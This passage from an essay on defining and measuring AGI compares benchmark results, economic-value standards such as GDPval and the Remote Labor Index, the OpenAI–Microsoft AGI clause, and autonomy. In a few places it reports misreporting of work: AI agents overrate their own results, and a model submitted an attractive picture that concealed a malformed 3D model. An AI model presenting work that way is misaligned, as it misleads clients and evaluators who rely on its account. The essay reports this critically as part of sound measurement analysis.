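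Goldfeder and colleagues object instead that any definition based on performance leads to an ever-expanding set of benchmarks, because there is always another task to test. But a measure can use a sample of tasks. A driving examiner watches someone park on two or three streets and infers that they can park on others. This works because we know roughly what other streets are like. For intelligence, there is no agreed description of the tasks the sample should represent, so Majumdar's demand to specify the distribution of tasks is useful here.

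Revising the task list helps only if researchers do it for good reasons. A critic could add a task whenever a model succeeds, or a company could drop the tasks its model fails. One safeguard would be to rescore older models on each new version, so that readers can see how much of a change in the total score comes from the models and how much from the list.

### GPT-6 Astra on several measures

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. These include benchmarks, the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by originating something its designers cannot explain from its design, and a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage regard success at eight or more of the tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

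| Measure | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
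| AutomationBench | 41.4% |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Perhaps one or two, by Marcus's estimate |

The estimate in the last row, from Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026), is the judgement of a critic who helped write the list, not a test result. Even so, one model can score nearly perfectly on one proposed measure and fall far short on another. These results don't contradict each other, because ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns one family of games, while Marcus and Brundage deliberately chose tasks that have little in common.

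The entries for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test rely on earlier models. Astra probably kept most of their abilities, but the society says that results from several systems do not show what one system can do. By that rule, Astra would need to take both tests itself.

Astra's average score on the seven benchmarks is 64% or 69%, depending on which ARC-AGI-3 score we use, and its lowest score is 41%, but neither number measures how general Astra is. Very few people could solve any of the FrontierMath problems, so Astra's 97.6% is far above an ordinary adult's level. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench could be above or below that level, depending on how people do on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues' percentiles would make the scores comparable, but testers would first have to give all seven benchmarks to the same sample of people.

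Several of the older proposals require a body. Astra can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen without a robot, so if a list includes this task, scoring by the lowest result would give Astra zero. This failure wouldn't count on a list like Hendrycks and colleagues', which leaves out physical abilities.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh says the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. That seems right, but some comparisons are still clear. Astra is more general than Deep Blue on any reasonably varied list of tasks, because Deep Blue could only play chess. The comparison between Astra and Ruth, the removals driver, is much less clear. Astra knows far more mathematics and law, while Ruth can load a van, calm an anxious customer on the doorstep and get a piano down a flight of stairs. To say which is more general,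 we would have to decide how much each task counts, and wages are one ready-made way to do that.

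## Should generality be measured by economic value?

We could use wages to weight different kinds of work when comparing an AI system with people. If an hour of translating contracts pays twice as much as an hour of loading vans, translation could count twice as much. We wouldn't have to invent the weights ourselves, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues did when they gave each of their ten abilities ten points. By this measure, a system would be an AGI once it could do enough of the work that people do for pay.

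### Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's Charter

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by performing the jobs that people ordinarily do. His lecture slides list jobs including financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so the test was not limited to office work. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* treats making coffee in a stranger's home as a special case of the test. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, calls the test more demanding than requiring a robot to earn a university degree.

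Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. This measure uses jobs as its list of tasks, but it measures breadth, because a badly paid job counts as much as a well-paid one. He also argued for general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, much as a new employee does, rather than a separate program for each job.

OpenAI's Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (April 2018) reported on, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires machines to do better than people, whereas Nilsson required only acceptable work. "Most economically valuable work" could mean either most of the kinds of work that have economic value or the work that accounts for most of the value. OpenAI's *Our vision for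 the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", a description that doesn't mention work.

An economic standard has several advantages. Paid work varies widely, because people will pay for almost anything they can't do or would rather not do themselves. The tasks come from what people want done, so they are less likely to be the ones researchers find easy to test. Buyers also have a good reason to judge the results carefully, since a mistranslated contract could cost them money. The standard also tracks consequences people care about. A government preparing for unemployment would learn more from the share of paid work that machines can do than from a geometric mean of ten abilities.

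### Two samples of paid work

To apply the standard, researchers need a sample of paid work and someone to judge the results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mainly digital occupations that account for the most wages. Workers in these 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work.

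Other members of the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, although the model's style may sometimes have revealed it. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as or better than the professional 47.6% of the time.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The projects include architectural plans, product animations, music and data analysis. Each system receives the original brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best system was an agent called Manus, which succeeded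 on 2.5% of the projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks written by professionals | 240 projects, most from freelancers |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Later score in 2026 | About 85% (April) | 15.8% (July) |

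The February scores come from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83.0% of GDPval comparisons, and in April it reported about 85% for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks, but its version of the benchmark compares models with each other, so it doesn't measure how often they match a professional.

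The July score, for Claude Fable 5, comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly higher early figure of 16.1%, based on only 218 of the projects. Part of the improvement since 2025 probably came from giving the newer models up to 24 hours for each project and a much larger budget. More capable models have come out since July, so current systems would probably score higher.

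### Why one score was 74% and the other 4%

In February 2026, GDPval results alone suggested that AI was overtaking professionals, while Remote Labor Index results alone suggested that it could do hardly any paid work. Different models held the two records, but this explains very little of the gap, because GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists it at 2.5% with medium effort.

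The freelance projects take people about four times as long as the GDPval tasks, but this may not explain why models found them harder. Models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline among the freelance projects. Models failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

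The kind of output probably matters more. Models in early 2026 were much better at text than at pictures, sound or 3D objects, and GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. To check a 3D model, a system has to open it in design software and look at it from several angles. When a client wanted a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

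An evaluator who looked only at the picture might have accepted it. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as successful, whereas people accepted only 6.3%. One advantage of the economic standard is that buyers judge the results, and these benchmarks share it only if their evaluators look at the work as closely as a buyer would.

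Neither score measures how much of the economy AI could run. Both benchmarks exclude physical work and projects that require conversation with a client or colleagues. GDPval also gives the model all the information it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham therefore think even very high scores would mean that professionals delegate more tasks to AI, not that AI takes over whole jobs.

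More realistic tests are possible, but they are harder to compare. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their research organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context and use the organisation's tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% of the points on a marking scheme, which doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the organisation's jobs.

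### AGI in a contract

OpenAI's definition had financial consequences because of its agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor. The agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. OpenAI therefore had a motive to declare AGI early, Microsoft had a motive to dispute it, and the Charter's wording was vague enough that they could have disagreed about whether it had been met.

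In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. This test would be easier to apply than the Charter's, but it has much less to do with intelligence. A program that only designed one extremely successful drug might pass. Even a system that could do every human job might fail, if competitors with similar systems drove its price down to what it cost to run.

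In October 2025, the companies changed the arrangement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032, even for models developed after AGI, so the panel's decision mattered less. But OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

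The clause no longer seems to matter, since Brockman said at Astra's launch that the term had no contractual consequences. In April 2026, OpenAI had published new principles that focused more on the present than its 2018 Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). No panel had to decide whether Astra was an AGI, so we don't know what test the experts would have used.

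### One valuable task or nine cheaper ones

Suppose an economy has ten kinds of task. One accounts for 60% of all wages, and the other nine together account for 40%. System A can do only the task that accounts for 60%, while System B can do the other nine.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 1 | 9 |
| Share of wages before anyone uses the systems | 60% | 40% |
| Share after the price of A's task falls by 90% | 13% | 87% |

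System A does most of the work, measured by economic value, although it is as narrow as a chess program. System B is clearly broader and would also score higher on Nilsson's measure if we treat each task as a job. Either system could rank higher under the Charter, depending on whether "most" refers to the value of the work or the number of tasks.

In the first results of the Remote Labor Index, Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 completed four, but GPT-5 was ahead by value. Freelancers had charged $1,180 for the projects that GPT-5 completed and $858 for those that Grok 4 completed. With so few completed projects, one more success could have changed the order. Manus led by both measures, but the 2.5% of projects it completed accounted for only 1.2% of the total value of all the projects.

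The last row of the table shows a further problem. Wages can change once a machine does the work. Suppose System A's owner charges a tenth of what people used to charge. If people buy the same amount of work and no other prices change, the task that used to earn $60 out of every $100 now earns $6 out of $46, or 13%. System B's share rises to 87%. The ranking by value has reversed, although neither system's abilities have changed.

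Mazeika and colleagues expect prices to fall and call their measure of this "autoflation". It is the percentage by which the cost of completing all 240 projects falls when clients can use AI wherever it does acceptable work more cheaply.

A system's economic value could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its ability, because market prices change. Prices in freelance markets are already changing, and not all in the same direction. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of more than two million Upwork contracts. In the categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on the difficulty of earning extra income, reports that in early 2026 Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative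 AI and creative production than a year earlier, but the average contract paid 13% less. If both figures cover the same contracts, their total value rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65). OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

One solution is to fix the prices. The Remote Labor Index does this by valuing each project at what the freelancer originally charged, even if a machine can later do it for less. Later price changes then don't affect the measure, but someone has to choose which year's prices to use. If most of a country's wages once went to farm workers, a few types of farm machine might cover most of the work by value at the prices of that time, but very little of it at today's. Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of AGI that people can assess, and this one is hard to assess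 until people agree on a year.

### What pay leaves out

When Ruth helps a friend move house on a Saturday, she uses the same skills as she does at work on Monday, but nobody pays her. An economic measure would count only Monday's work. It would also count a childminder's work but not a parent's. Defenders of the measure could include unpaid work by estimating what it would cost to hire someone to do it. That would cover child care and cooking, but it is hard to see how they would price being a good friend.

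Unpaid abilities matter because people have general intelligence whether or not they earn anything. A six-year-old has no job but can learn a new game, tell a story and figure out why a toy broke. If general intelligence means the ability to learn, as Voss and Chollet hold, much of the best evidence for it comes from children too young to work.

A system's earnings also depend on whether anyone is willing and able to use it. A diagnostic system may earn much less in a country that requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis than in one that does not. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy, because laws and working habits had to change. They tested models directly so that they would not have to wait for adoption.

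Their own figures show how much checking can reduce the value of a model's work. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes for a GDPval task, while GPT-5 was 90 times as fast and took about 4 minutes. But a professional needed 109 minutes to check the result, and judges preferred GPT-5's work only 39% of the time. If a professional had to redo the other 61%, the average time would be:

4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

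The saving is then only about 11%. This estimate may be too low, because some of the losing work was still usable. But it also leaves out the harm from dangerous mistakes, and other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic. A client who couldn't tell which results those were might reasonably do the work without the model.

These difficulties affect the profit test much more than the Charter. The Charter's standard is whether systems outperform people, so a ban on using them would not count against them. The profit test depends on a market for the work, and a good system can earn very little if the law, the cost of checking its output or customers' distrust keeps it out of use.

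### Does AGI have to be autonomous?

The Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", but Chen and colleagues deny that general intelligence requires autonomy. They give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which answers only when asked. If the oracle always answered correctly, an accountant could ask it how to treat each invoice, and Ruth could ask it where to put each piece of furniture, but both would still have to come to work. The oracle could be extremely useful without meeting the Charter's definition.

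"Autonomous" can mean able to work without step-by-step instructions, or able to form one's own goals. Ruth is autonomous in the first sense, since her customers decide what she moves and where she takes it, but she can do the job without anyone telling her each step. The Charter probably means this sense, because it is about doing work. Conner, the Daily Nous commenter, considers forming one's own goals part of general intelligence, but an employer might prefer a machine that doesn't do it.

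Working without step-by-step help does require ability, because a worker has to notice missing information, plan ahead and check the result. GPT-5 often failed to check its work. More than half of the PDF documents it produced for GDPval contained stray black squares, which disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it detailed instructions for producing and inspecting its files. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents tended to overrate their own work, so it added another agent to criticise each result. Most adults check important work at least sometimes without a reminder, so a system that can't do this lacks part of the range of human abilities.

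Autonomy depends on permission as well as ability. A junior doctor does not become less intelligent when a hospital requires a supervisor to approve her prescriptions. A developer may also make a model ask before every action because a mistake would be dangerous, even if the model could do the whole job alone. A lack of autonomy is therefore evidence against generality only when it comes from a lack of ability. Chen and colleagues give the better account of intelligence, but OpenAI had good reason to include autonomy in a definition about work, because a system that needs constant supervision will replace far fewer people.

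### Economic impact and the word "general"

Defenders of the economic standard can accept most of these objections, because the Charter sets out a company's mission and was never meant as a theory of intelligence. Its standard was meant to identify AI that would change society enough to make the distribution of its benefits urgent. For this purpose, it is reasonable to give more weight to work that many people depend on for their income, and it matters little whether a psychologist would call the system intelligent.

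This is a good defence, but then the Charter's definition does not explain what makes an intelligence general. The definition uses the plural "systems", so it seems that a company could meet it with hundreds of separate programs, each as narrow as Deep Blue. Together they might do most paid work and put millions of people out of a job, although none of them could learn a task outside its own domain. Conversely, Voss's animal-like system could be general without doing any paid work better than a person.

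Economic performance can still be evidence of generality. Mazeika and colleagues compare AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living. Those people could train for other work, but the calculator could not do it. Mazeika and colleagues think that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have many of the same general skills as people, and so could take over new jobs as they appeared, as long as its developers hadn't fitted it too closely to the existing tasks.

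That condition matters because developers have a strong financial reason to train models on whatever work pays best. A system might do a thousand existing jobs because its developers prepared it for each one, yet be no better than the calculator at a job they hadn't prepared it for. Employers could test this by giving the system a job that did not exist when it was trained, with the same instruction and practice as a new recruit. This would be close to what Nilsson wanted. Learning the job would be evidence of generality even if the job paid very little.
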